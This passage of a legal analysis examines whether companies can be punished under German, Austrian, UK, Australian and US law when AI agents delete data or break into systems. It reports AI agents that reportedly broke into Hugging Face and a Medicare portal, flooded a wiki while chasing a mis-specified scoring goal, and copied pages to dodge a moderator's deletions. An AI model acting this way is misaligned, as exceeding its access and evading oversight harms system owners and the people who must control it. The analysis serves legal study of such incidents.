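A company can also point to the danger to itself as evidence against intent. In its first ruling on the race, *Zur Bedeutung der Eigengefährdung für das Vorliegen von bedingtem Tötungsvorsatz* (2018), the BGH held that drivers who know they are risking their own lives may well be trusting that nothing will happen. OpenAI's agents knocked out one of the company's own services before they broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that its staff had good reason to want them contained. The argument is weaker for a company than for a driver, because companies regularly take greater risks with their money than people would take with their own bodies. It also failed when H's case was decided a second time. The trial court found that he expected only light injuries to himself, since his modern car would hit the weaker side of the other one. An operator is similarly well protected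 if it keeps good backups of its own data and sends its agent to work on other people's.

Motive also matters. H wanted to win and enjoy the feeling of superiority. Few managers would knowingly accept the loss of customers' data to save a little on disks, so a manager who made such a small saving probably did not believe the data would be lost. A laboratory trying to release a model before its competitors has a stronger reason to accept a risk.

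Courts are also especially careful about finding an intent to kill. A judge will probably believe more readily that someone accepted the loss of some files than that they accepted a death, so defendants in computer cases may benefit less from doubts about intent than drivers do.

### Which damage must the operator have seen coming?

For section 303a, intent under section 16 must cover the facts that the data are someone else's and that the agent may delete or alter them. It doesn't have to cover the victim's name, so an operator doesn't need to have thought of Hugging Face or any other particular company. H had never heard of the man he killed, and it was enough that he expected cars to cross.

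The course of events matters more. According to the BGH, a court must ask whether the defendant saw this kind of event as possible and accepted it. H had thought of hitting a crossing car from the side, and that is what happened, so it did not help him that he had not thought of meeting a lorry. German courts also ignore small departures from what the defendant imagined, as long as the actual events were within ordinary experience and do not change how the act should be judged.

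An operator has foreseen enough for section 303a if they know that this agent, with this access, may get into other people's systems and change data there, even if they don't know which system or how. Knowing only that AI agents sometimes do unwanted things is too general to count as foreseeing a deletion. Foreseeing that the agent might read other people's data is also not enough, because the offence requires at least an alteration.

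The test requires only a low probability. At the UK AI Security Institute's rate of about 8 per cent, trouble in a single run is not practically certain, but it could well be "not entirely remote". But knowing the probability satisfies at most the knowledge part of the test.

### When a company learns what its agent is doing

In 2018 the BGH overturned both drivers' first convictions, chiefly because the trial court had found that they accepted a death only when they entered the junction, and that by then neither could have avoided a crash. Intent must exist when a person does the thing that causes the harm or fails to do something that would have prevented it, and intent formed later is legally irrelevant.

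For an AI agent, the first moment that matters for intent is usually the start of the run. What the operator learns after the damage cannot make that start intentional. However, unlike a car that can no longer brake, an agent that runs for days may still be stoppable. As long as somebody can switch it off, they can commit the offence by failing to do so.

Section 13 punishes a failure to act only if the person had a legal duty to prevent the result and the failure is equivalent to actively causing it. The penalty may then be lower. The best-known application to a company is the leather-spray case of 1990 (BGHSt 37, 106). From late 1980, customers of a company that made leather-care sprays reported breathing difficulties after using them, and some had fluid in their lungs. The company investigated and changed the formula, but the reports continued. At a meeting on 12 May 1981, the managing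 directors decided to improve the warnings on the cans and to recall the sprays only if further tests showed a genuine defect. More customers fell ill after that decision.

For injuries before the meeting, the directors were guilty at most of negligence. For later injuries, the BGH upheld convictions for intentional bodily injury, because the directors by then knew the sprays could hurt people and had left them on the market. They had a duty to recall the sprays because their company had created the danger, even if nobody had been careless when the cans were first sold.

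The case fits AI agents rather well. The court found that the sprays had caused the injuries because it could rule out other causes, even though nobody had identified the harmful ingredient. Managers who know that their agent is deleting other people's files therefore can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody understands why. The court also didn't let a director escape liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted a recall. That would matter in a company where several people could have stopped a run and each left it to the rest.

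The comparison fails for damage done before the warning. The directors could also be punished for their earlier carelessness, because negligent bodily injury is a crime in Germany. Deleting data negligently is not a crime, so sections 303a and 303b don't cover what an agent deletes before anyone notices. That gives companies a reason not to monitor their agents closely. A manager who avoids looking because they already suspect damage may have seen the risk and accepted it, but one who never thought about monitoring can't be convicted of this offence.

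### Both versions of the backup example

In the first version, the act required by section 303a is easy to establish. The customers paid the hosting company to store their archives, and the company had no right to delete them. The prosecution still fails on intent, because nobody on the staff considered that the archives might be deleted.

A charge of computer sabotage would be doubtful even with proof of intent. Nobody had opened the archives for a year, and the customers' daily work continued as before. The defence could say that the deletion disrupted nothing until somebody needed to restore a file. The prosecution would answer that keeping backups is data processing of substantial importance to a business. That reply is sensible, but a court might still require a disruption that somebody experienced. Under section 303a, the prosecution would not need to show disruption, because deletion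 is enough.

In the variant where the manager had read the engineer's report on the trial run, the knowledge part is hard to dispute, because the agent had already deleted customers' files under the same conditions. Losing backups instead of live files is probably a small departure from what the manager could imagine, because Section 303a protects both alike and both were customers' files that the agent deleted to save space.

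The manager's best argument against having accepted the damage is that the engineer had restored the lost files from the company's own copies after the trial, so the manager may have trusted that the company could always do this. This is a strong argument against a charge of computer sabotage, because a quick repair may prevent any serious disruption. It is weaker against a charge under section 303a. Someone who expects the agent to delete customers' files and staff to restore them has accepted that the customers will be without their data for a while, and that may already count as suppressing it.

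If the manager changed nothing and gave no reason for expecting a better result, a conviction under section 303a seems possible. If the manager added the instruction "do not delete live data" and believed this solved the problem, a court would more likely find conscious negligence and therefore acquit.

A third version follows the leather-spray case. On the first evening of a three-day run, a customer phones because an archive has disappeared, and an engineer confirms that the agent deleted it. The manager lets the run continue so that the savings show up in this month's accounts. From that evening the manager knows that the agent is deleting customers' archives and could stop it. The manager's company created the danger, and the manager no longer has any serious basis for trusting that no more files will disappear. The case for intent is stronger for the archives lost after the call than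 for any other loss in any version of the example.

### DseWiki: 13,000 edits or 18,000?

In the spring of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a small German-language wiki for software developers. Helmut Leitner, a developer in Graz, Austria, runs the wiki. According to Fortune (2026), researchers believe that these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. They had permission to use the web, so they did not have to escape from a closed environment.

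The agents had to look up figures, such as wages in US census data, in timed rounds. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, reports that the time allowed fell from 65 seconds to as little as 13. Later groups of agents received questions that earlier groups had already answered, so a note on a public wiki could give them the answers. The goal was again mis-specified, because the scoring rewarded quick, correct answers and ignored the state of somebody else's website.

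Willison dates the first link lists on DseWiki to 24 May. A human moderator noticed them on 2 June and began deleting them. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June they detected that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

Published counts differ mainly because they cover different things. The researchers' figure of about 18,000 posts covers six wikis, according to Cornelißen, while Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone. The published dataset contains 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* attributes all 18,000 posts to DseWiki, probably a simplification. The exact number would hardly matter to a court, since all the counts are very large.

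It is already uncertain whether the case meets the first element of section 303b, which requires that the wiki's data processing was of substantial importance to someone. Krone's *Warum KI-Agenten Website aus Graz kapern wollten* calls the wiki a popular meeting place for programmers. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes it as largely inactive, with only about 20 edits, presumably over some recent period, since the wiki has 2,640 pages. For private operators, German lawyers usually ask whether the processing plays a central part in the person's life or work. A quiet hobby site might not meet that test, though a professionally run wiki service might.

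Serious disruption is easier to argue. The agents created about 4,584 pages, nearly twice as many as people had written since 2001. At his busiest, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while about 400 new ones appeared. Business Today (2026) puts his effort at tens of hours over six weeks. The agents also replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and each time somebody restored it. On 4 September, Leitner ended 25 years of open editing by requiring a password. However, the site stayed online, and Reuters, quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *OpenAIs Agenten*, found the behaviour in some ways "closer to spam" than to hacking.

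The prosecution would have to identify an alteration of existing data. Adding a page alters little existing data, and a wiki invites strangers to add pages. Replacing the front page is more likely to qualify, because permission to edit hardly covers deleting what others wrote. Flooding a site with entries looks more like No. 2 of section 303b, but that requires someone who wanted to cause a disadvantage. The agents were looking for answers, and no person at OpenAI is known to have wanted anything from DseWiki.

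The evidence on intent also favours OpenAI's staff. The agents' environment let them fetch web pages but blocked the type of request that normally submits a form. DseWiki's old software accepted changes through either type of request. OpenAI apparently assumed that the agents could only read pages. Willison calls this assumption naive, and it probably was, but a person who believes that an agent can only read has not seen an alteration as possible and is at most negligent.

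People at OpenAI seem to have acted once they learned of the problem. According to Fortune, the edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki. If they stopped the agents at that point, they did what the leather-spray directors failed to do. The burst of edits in early July could support a case for conditional intent, though only for those last edits, if someone who knew about June had restarted agents with the same access and without fixing the problem. Nobody has publicly shown who started those agents or what that person knew. Deutschlandfunk's *Offenbar erneuter Zwischenfall bei OpenAI* (2026) reports that those responsible had known of the incident for weeks before it became public. That may be a fair criticism of their openness, but knowledge gained after the edits cannot prove intent. OpenAI calls the episode a *Fehlausrichtung*, or misalignment, as Wiener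 Zeitung's *Angriff auf österreichische Website* reports.

Volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but most of the new finds had not been linked to any company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the DseWiki case. The owners of the other sites could report an offence but could not yet name anyone to investigate.

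### German or Austrian law?

All this assumes that German law applies, which is doubtful. Under sections 3 and 9 of the German Criminal Code, it applies if the offender acted in Germany or if a result that is an element of the offence occurred there. Deutschlandfunk places DseWiki at the Technical University of Dresden, which would mean the damage occurred in Germany. But Cornelißen's account that the wiki runs on Leitner's Austrian service is better supported, because Leitner confirmed to the Austrian broadcaster ORF that it is his. German law could still apply under section 7 if the victim was a German national and the act was also punishable where it took place.

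Austria's Criminal Code has two similar offences. Section 126a covers anyone who harms another person by altering, deleting, suppressing or making unusable data that they are not entitled to control alone. Section 126b covers serious disruption of a computer system by entering or transmitting data. Unlike No. 2 of the German section 303b, it does not require an intention to cause a disadvantage, so it fits a flood of unwanted entries better. But DseWiki kept working, and filling a wiki with rubbish may not seriously disrupt the computer system that runs it.

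Austrian law also requires intent unless a statute provides otherwise. Under section 5 of the Austrian criminal code, an offender has the lowest form of intent if they seriously consider the result possible and accept it. Germany has left this definition to the courts. Someone at OpenAI who thought the agents could only read the wiki would lack intent under Austrian law too. Austria can convict companies as well as people, but to convict a company of an intentional offence by an employee, the prosecution must still show that the employee acted intentionally.

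## Do the laws of Britain, Australia and the treaties reach further?

British and Australian law can cover some damage that the CFAA and German law do not. In both countries, someone who risked the damage without intending it can be guilty, even an insider with lawful access to the system. But the defendant must have known that the act was unauthorised, and people whose AI agent pursues a mis-specified goal rarely know that in advance.

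### Recklessness in the Computer Misuse Act

Section 3 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to anyone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows at the time that it is unauthorised, and either intends to cause impairment or is reckless about causing it. Impairment includes hindering access to data or making data unreliable, even temporarily. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. The original version required intent to cause impairment, and Parliament added recklessness in 2006.

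English courts take their test of recklessness from *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had lit newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out on the concrete. It spread to the shop and did about £1 million of damage. Under the old rule, the boys were guilty if the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable adult. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed their convictions. It held that a person is reckless about a result only if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances they know of. Unlike the American Model Penal Code, this test does not require the risk to be substantial. A small known risk can be enough if the reason for taking it was poor, so a manager who knowingly risks customers' files to save money on disks could be reckless.

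Other parts of section 3 suit AI agents fairly well. "Doing an act" includes causing an act to be done, so an operator can still be liable when software chose and carried out the steps. The recklessness also need not relate to any particular computer or data. An operator who starts thousands of runs, practically certain that some will do damage, can't plead ignorance of whose files would be damaged.

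### Knowing that the act is unauthorised

Under British law, an act is authorised if the person who does it or causes it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done, or has consent from someone who is both. In the backup example, the hosting company is responsible for its own servers but is unlikely to be entitled to decide that its customers' archives should be deleted. The deletion may therefore be unauthorised even though the agent's access was lawful. This makes the insider's defence that defeats the CFAA charge much weaker in Britain.

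A British prosecutor would still lose the first version of the example. The staff expected no deletions, so they can't have known the agent would make unauthorised ones. The same goes for OpenAI's staff in the Hugging Face case, who, as far as anyone knows, believed the agents were attacking only OpenAI's own test systems.

The case is harder if the manager had read the report on the trial run. The manager then knows that the customers have not agreed to any deletion and that the agent may delete files anyway. The prosecution could argue that this is enough, because the offence requires knowledge only of the missing consent, and recklessness is enough for the rest. The defence would answer that nobody can know that an act is unauthorised without knowing that it will happen. The defence probably has the better reading, because section 3 requires the knowledge "at the time when he does the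 act", and at that time the manager knows only that they are starting a program on the company's own servers.

This obstacle largely disappears once someone learns what the agent is doing. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had accidentally started the fire and did nothing about it once he knew. A manager who hears on the first evening that archives are disappearing and lets the run continue is in much the same position. A court would have to extend the rule from fires to computers, but that does not seem a large step.

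Section 3 is narrower than the CFAA in one respect. If the manager sends the agent into a customer's own server after the customer has withdrawn permission, the CFAA covers even damage that nobody could have foreseen. In Britain, the manager would face only a charge under section 1, which covers intentional access that the person knows is unauthorised and carries at most two years in prison.

The ordinary offence of criminal damage would avoid the knowledge problem, because the Criminal Damage Act 1971 requires only recklessness about damaging someone else's property. But the Act excludes changes to the contents of a computer unless they impair the physical condition of the computer or its storage. An operator could therefore be guilty of criminal damage for recklessly letting an agent burn out someone else's power line, but not for letting it wipe a hospital's records.

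### Serious damage, and the developer

Parliament added section 3ZA in 2015. It covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Damage to human welfare includes disrupting health services or supplies of food, water or energy. Recklessness is again enough. The maximum penalty is 14 years in prison, or life if the act causes, or creates a significant risk of, death, illness, injury or serious damage to national security.

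Section 3ZA is the British offence closest to the disasters that AI safety researchers worry about, but it has the same knowledge requirement as section 3 and also requires an unauthorised act. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the power company had put the coding agent in charge of its grid software, so section 3ZA would probably not apply, regardless of how many people lost power.

A developer that sells an agent to an operator is even harder to convict. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used to commit, or assist in, one of these offences. If the operator lacks the necessary knowledge, it commits no offence that the program could assist. Krook explains that a developer could be an accessory only if it intended to assist or encourage the crime. Selling a product with a known tendency to overstep falls well short of that.

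### The Law Commission on gaps in the mental element

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, works through the same problem with a financial crime. A company lets an AI system write to investors without anyone checking the messages. The system learns that false statements sell better and starts making them. Knowingly or recklessly making such statements to win investors is a crime, but nobody at the company knew these were false, and what the system "knew" is irrelevant. The company may not have been reckless either, because it was unaware of any particular statement and may not have foreseen the risk, or may have reasonably thought it remote.

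The Law Commission calls such a result, where the law holds nobody responsible, a "liability gap". It does not assume that every gap needs filling, since there are already harms for which nobody is liable, and it proposes no reforms.

Recklessness is enough for every element of the financial crime in this example, but the Computer Misuse Act requires knowledge for one element. Publicity about the 2026 break-ins therefore helps a prosecutor less under that Act, because it makes operators aware of a risk without giving them the required knowledge.

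### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI used an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

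The agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. According to an email OpenAI later sent to Services Australia, the agency in charge, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes a company statement that its models "took actions we did not intend".

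OpenAI had noted the incident by 12 August, after reviewing records of billions of test and training runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the email until the next afternoon. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome laws requiring them to report such breaches. They also acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to tell anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

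In September, the Australian government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether there had been a crime. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents breached Medicare systems* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the incident "definitely does raise questions" about that. But the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare hack*, a digest of other outlets' reports. The digest also says the agent broke no current law, but it doesn't name anyone who holds that view. The police's answer does not support that claim, because they gave a procedural reason and no opinion on the offences.

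### Reading and damaging under Australian law

Part 10.7 of Australia's federal Criminal Code separates getting at data from impairing them:

- Section 478.1 covers unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, meaning data behind an access control system. The defendant must intend the access or modification and know that it is unauthorised. The maximum is two years in prison.
- Section 477.2 covers unauthorised modification of data. The defendant must know that the modification is unauthorised and be reckless about whether it will impair access to data or their reliability, security or operation. The maximum is ten years, and the prosecution need not prove any actual impairment.

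The agent's reading of internal files falls under section 478.1. The defence might dispute that the files were restricted, since the agent got in through a flaw in a public page. But Marles said the agent had "scaled the fence" despite the portal's security measures, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The test file counts as a modification because the code's definition includes adding data, but it is a weak basis for a charge under section 477.2 unless somebody at OpenAI saw a risk that the agent would weaken the server's security.

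Under Part 10.7, a person causes access or modification if their conduct substantially contributes to it. OpenAI's staff set the task and started the run, so the use of an agent does not in itself prevent a prosecution. The difficulty is again proving what the staff knew. If OpenAI is right that it learned of the breach only in August, nobody there intended the access in June or knew that it was unauthorised, and both charges fail.

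Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded", as quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Under the law's present wording, that argument is a complete defence if true.

The Australian code defines intention to include awareness that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. A laboratory that reran a flawed test after it had led to a dozen break-ins could therefore intend the next one under the code, even without wanting it. An American prosecutor would have to persuade a court to read the CFAA that way.

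### Why the treaties stop at intent

The main treaties do not require states to punish unintentional acts. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 binds the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, among others. It requires them to criminalise damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing computer data without right (Article 4) and seriously hindering a computer system (Article 5), in both cases "when committed intentionally". Directive 2013/40/EU contains the same two offences, covering systems in Article 4 and data in Article 5. Under its preamble, states need not punish, for example, a person who does not know that their access is unauthorised. The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which needs forty ratifications to take effect, also requires intent. All three instruments require intent for the offence of unauthorised access too.

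States want such treaties largely to extradite suspects and obtain evidence from each other, which often requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Negotiators therefore look for conduct that nearly every legal system already condemns, which excludes careless deletion.

The treaties explain only part of the pattern, because the CFAA and the British Act are older than all of them and because the treaties set only a minimum. According to ITPro's *What is the Computer Misuse Act*, the British amendments of 2015 brought the EU directive into UK law, yet the new section 3ZA punishes recklessness, which the directive did not require. Australia's section 477.2 and two of the CFAA's damage offences also go further than the treaties. Germany and Austria require intent, but the drafters of the Budapest Convention left the meaning of "intentionally" to national law, so conditional intent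 counts.

Section 202a of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who gets past a security measure to access data not meant for them, and conditional intent is enough. A manager who seriously considers that an escaped agent may break into another company, accepts this and restarts the agent anyway could have the necessary state of mind in Germany, but probably not in the other three countries. The prosecution would still have to convince a court that the agent's access counts as the manager's. Prosecutors therefore have less to prove about damage in the common-law countries than in Germany, but more to prove about access.

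The table gives the lowest mental state that is enough under each law.

| Law | For access, or for the lack of authorisation | For damage | Beyond the treaties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CFAA (a)(2) | Intent | No damage needed | No |
| US: CFAA (a)(5)(A) | No access needed; knowing transmission | Intent | No |
| US: CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Intent | Recklessness | Yes |
| US: CFAA (a)(5)(C) | Intent | None | Yes |
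| Germany: section 202a | Conditional intent | No damage needed | No |
| Germany: sections 303a and 303b, No. 1 | No access needed | Conditional intent | No |
| Germany: section 303b, No. 2 | No access needed | Conditional intent, plus the intention of causing a disadvantage | No |
| Austria: sections 126a and 126b | No access needed | Conditional intent | No |
| UK: section 1 | Intent, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised | No damage needed | No |
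| UK: sections 3 and 3ZA | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Recklessness | Yes |
| Australia: section 478.1 | Intent, and knowledge that the access or modification is unauthorised | No damage needed | No |
| Australia: section 477.2 | Knowledge that the modification is unauthorised | Recklessness | Yes |
| Budapest Convention, Directive 2013/40/EU, UN convention | Intent | Intent | – |

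## Can anyone be punished for carelessness, or without fault?

None of the hacking and sabotage laws in the US, Germany, Britain or Australia makes carelessness alone a crime. If a prosecutor can prove only that the people behind an AI agent were careless, the case has to rest on something else, such as a death their carelessness caused or how the company supervised its business.

### Careless killing and silent telephones

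A few German offences do punish negligence. These are the likeliest to apply when an AI agent does damage:

| Section of the Criminal Code | What the careless person causes | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 222 | Someone's death | 5 years |
| 229 | Bodily injury | 3 years |
| 317(3) | Disruption of, or danger to, a public telecommunications system, by damaging, altering or disabling its equipment or cutting off its power | 1 year |

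If an agent that manages a mobile network sends faulty settings to the transmitters and they stop working, the staff who let it do so without testing first could be guilty under section 317. But the section protects physical equipment, so it probably does not cover an agent that only deletes the network's customer database. The section also requires a public telecommunications system, and a hobby wiki such as DseWiki hardly counts as one.

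Section 316b, which protects power and water supplies, does not punish negligence, though it is hard to see why telephones deserve more protection than electricity. In the earlier example of the power company whose agent loosened the safety thresholds, staff who carelessly caused a blackout would commit no offence under this section.

Sections 222 and 229 apply however the harm comes about. Suppose one of the hosting company's customers in the backup example is a hospital. Its server fails, the backup archive of its medication records is gone, and a patient dies of an allergy listed in them. The staff who gave the agent the power to delete could face a charge of negligent killing, although their careless deletion of the records was not a crime in itself.

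### Foreseeing what a learning system will do

To convict someone of negligently causing a death, a court would have to find that they could have foreseen the death and failed to take the necessary care. Gleß and Weigend (2014), in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht*, examine both conditions for machines that learn. Nobody can fully predict how such a machine will interpret a new situation. For example, the engineer of a driverless car may find out only after several accidents that it misreads priority signs in certain light.

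Gleß and Weigend reject the conclusion that an AI system's makers and users are never negligent because they cannot foresee what it will do. A zoo director who lets a tiger out cannot excuse himself to the person it bites by saying that tigers are unpredictable. (The Ivanti executive's comparison to a tiger in an unlocked cage fits a negligence offence well, though it fits the CFAA poorly.) One could instead conclude that makers and users must expect anything and so can foresee every kind of harm, but then the foreseeability requirement would no longer protect anyone.

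That goes rather far, because German courts require the result and the rough course of events to have been foreseeable, though not every detail. Anyone who stores a hospital's files can foresee that losing them may hurt a patient. It would be less convincing to convict someone whose agent disabled a ventilator while sorting holiday photographs, just because agents are known to behave unpredictably.

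In *Lernende Roboter und Fahrlässigkeitsdelikt*, Yuan also warns against excusing people too quickly because their systems look like black boxes. Machine learning involves many human decisions, and Yuan looks for the points where programmers' mistakes can amount to negligence. OpenAI's research model, whose training reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems, may be an example. People had chosen what that training would reward, and they could have checked what it was in fact rewarding.

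### How much risk does the public accept?

If nearly all harm is foreseeable, a finding of negligence depends on how much care the law demands. German courts demand a lot for dangerous products. According to Gleß and Weigend, a manufacturer must design a product to the current state of science and technology, test it adequately before selling it and monitor it afterwards. If unexpected dangers appear, the manufacturer must warn customers and, if necessary, recall the product.

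Applied strictly, these rules might keep some useful learning machines off the market. Gleß and Weigend think it would be unfair for society to enjoy a technology's benefits while using criminal law to put all its unavoidable risks on its suppliers. They would therefore weigh the risk against the benefit, an approach German lawyers know as accepted or permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*). A driverless car that very occasionally stops abruptly in an unplanned situation might be acceptable after sufficient tests, because such cars could do a lot of good, but a toy with the same fault would not be. Insurance or strict civil liability could pay for the remaining harm.

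Even when a risk is accepted, those who create it must still reduce the danger as far as possible. OpenAI, for example, would gain little by arguing that the risk was accepted, because it could have run its existing monitors without losing any benefit of the test. The public must also have accepted the particular risk. Gleß and Weigend thought in 2014 that people who shop online already accept the risk that software may misuse their personal data, much as someone who walks in a wood during a storm accepts the risk of falling branches. Hugging Face had hardly accepted in the same way the risk that another company's test might lead to a break-in on its servers.

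Gleß and Weigend argue that the defence cannot blame the machine as an independent third party that breaks the chain of responsibility, as long as nobody credits software with a will of its own. Even if people one day did, Gleß and Weigend would still hold the careless human responsible until the machine could be punished too, since otherwise nobody would answer for the harm.

### Would more care have prevented the harm?

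The prosecution must also prove that proper care would have prevented the result. In the cyclist case of 1957 (BGHSt 11, 1), a lorry driver overtook a drunk cyclist much too closely, and the cyclist fell under the wheels and died. The cyclist might well have died even if the driver had kept the proper distance, so the BGH did not hold the driver criminally responsible for the death.

This is a serious problem with systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. Suppose another week of testing would have had a 60 per cent chance of revealing that the agent deletes old archives. Under the courts' approach, the staff would not be guilty of the patient's death for skipping that week, because the patient might have died anyway. Some German scholars would convict them if skipping it clearly increased the risk. The effect of a simple barrier is easier to prove, because the hospital would still have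 had its archive if the agent had been unable to delete files.

It is also difficult to identify who was careless. Ibold (2024) discusses this "problem of many hands" in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht* and treats the company's duties separately from each individual's. At OpenAI, a member of the team that saw the message board may have had a duty to report it, and whoever let the tests resume may have had a duty to ask about earlier trouble. Neither person is automatically responsible for everything the other failed to do.

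### Fines for bad supervision

The *Act on Regulatory Offences* (Ordnungswidrigkeitengesetz) lets German authorities impose fines for careless management even when nobody has died. Under section 130, the owner of a business commits a regulatory offence by intentionally or negligently failing to take the supervisory measures needed to prevent certain breaches of duty in the business. Section 9 extends this to directors. If a director commits this offence, section 30 lets the authorities fine the company too. Where the underlying breach is a crime, the usual maximum fine is €1 million for the director and €10 million for the company, though the company's fine can go higher to take away its profit from the breach.

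But somebody must have committed that underlying breach, and it must be punishable by a criminal penalty or a fine. It must also be a breach that proper supervision would have prevented or made much harder. The authorities do not have to identify the culprit, but they must show that there was one.

Section 130 does not apply to the first version of the backup example because there is no underlying crime. Deleting customers' data is a crime only if someone does it with at least conditional intent, and nobody on the staff had that. In the variant with the failed trial run, the manager may have accepted that the agent would delete customers' files again. If so, there is an underlying crime, and section 130 can apply to directors who knew nothing of it but had set up no checks on managers who restart an agent after an accident.

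The agent's own deletion probably cannot take the place of the missing breach. There is a sensible argument that it should. Section 130 exists because owners delegate work and should not be able to shed their duties by doing so, and an owner who delegates to software needs supervision rules as much as one who delegates to staff. But the section covers only breaches that carry a penalty, and a program cannot be penalised. The constitutional ban on extending punishment by analogy also applies to regulatory offences. Even a court that treated the agent as an employee would have to find that it had acted with intent, which would again mean treating a machine as capable of guilt.

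Data protection law leaves a smaller gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that stores personal data for others must protect it against accidental loss. Authorities can fine a company that breaches this duty up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), which concerned a property company accused of keeping tenants' data for too long, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that authorities must prove intent or negligence but need not trace the breach to a particular manager. The hosting company could therefore be fined even in the first version if the archives contained names and addresses, though the GDPR would not apply if they contained only engineering drawings.

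### Companies that tolerate break-ins

EU law has a supervision rule specifically for computer crime. Article 10 of Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to make a company liable if poor supervision by someone in a leading position has allowed "a person under its authority" to commit one of the directive's offences for the company's benefit. This rule has the same gap as section 130, because an AI agent is not a person and the offences require intent. It is also doubtful that OpenAI benefited from the Hugging Face break-in, which did not improve the agents' scores.

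Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company itself can be at fault. Section 12.3 treats a company as having the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this by showing, among other ways, that a corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance with the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Corporate culture" includes attitudes, policies and practices in the whole company or in the part where the activity took place.

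This could matter for the Medicare portal, even if nobody at OpenAI knew of that breach in June. A prosecutor might point out that the internal agent lacked the public models' safeguards and that the records were reviewed weeks too late. If internal messages showed that staff dismissed earlier escapes, there would be a reasonable case that the company tolerated unauthorised access.

Weak safeguards alone would probably not satisfy the culture rule, since a laboratory can be careless about containment without tolerating break-ins. The prosecution must also attribute the physical act to the company through an employee, officer or agent, where "agent" means someone with authority to act for the company. OpenAI's staff started the run, which may satisfy this condition. Prosecutors have rarely relied on the culture rule, so it is uncertain how broadly courts would apply it.

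### Crimes without fault in American law

American law has a group of crimes, called public-welfare offences, for which the prosecution need not prove any guilty state of mind. They mostly concern things such as food and medicines, which can hurt many people who cannot check them. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager who had the power to prevent such an offence and failed to use it can be guilty of the offence.

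The Supreme Court laid the foundation in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs, relabelled them and shipped them to customers. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or too weak. The Court upheld his conviction without proof that he knew about these defects. It accepted that the law could burden someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

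In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, who had been fined $250 over signs of rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. He learned of the problem after an inspection and relied on subordinates to deal with it, but a second inspection found more signs of rats. The Court upheld the conviction because Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, though it left room for a defence that he had been powerless to do so.

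The penalties can include prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld three-month prison sentences for the owner and the chief operating officer of an Iowa egg company whose eggs had spread salmonella. The government conceded it had no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated when the company sold them. One of the two judges in the majority wrote separately that the doctrine requires negligence, and thought the men had been negligent. The third judge would not have allowed prison sentences.

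Suppose a food company tells its agent to cut a cold store's electricity bill, and the agent switches the freezers off at night. Spoiled meat reaches shops in several states. An executive with authority over the cold store could be guilty under the doctrine even if nobody had told him about the agent. He would have difficulty arguing that he was powerless to prevent the harm if he could have kept the agent away from the freezers. If the same agent had instead deleted the backups of a thousand companies, the doctrine would not apply to him.

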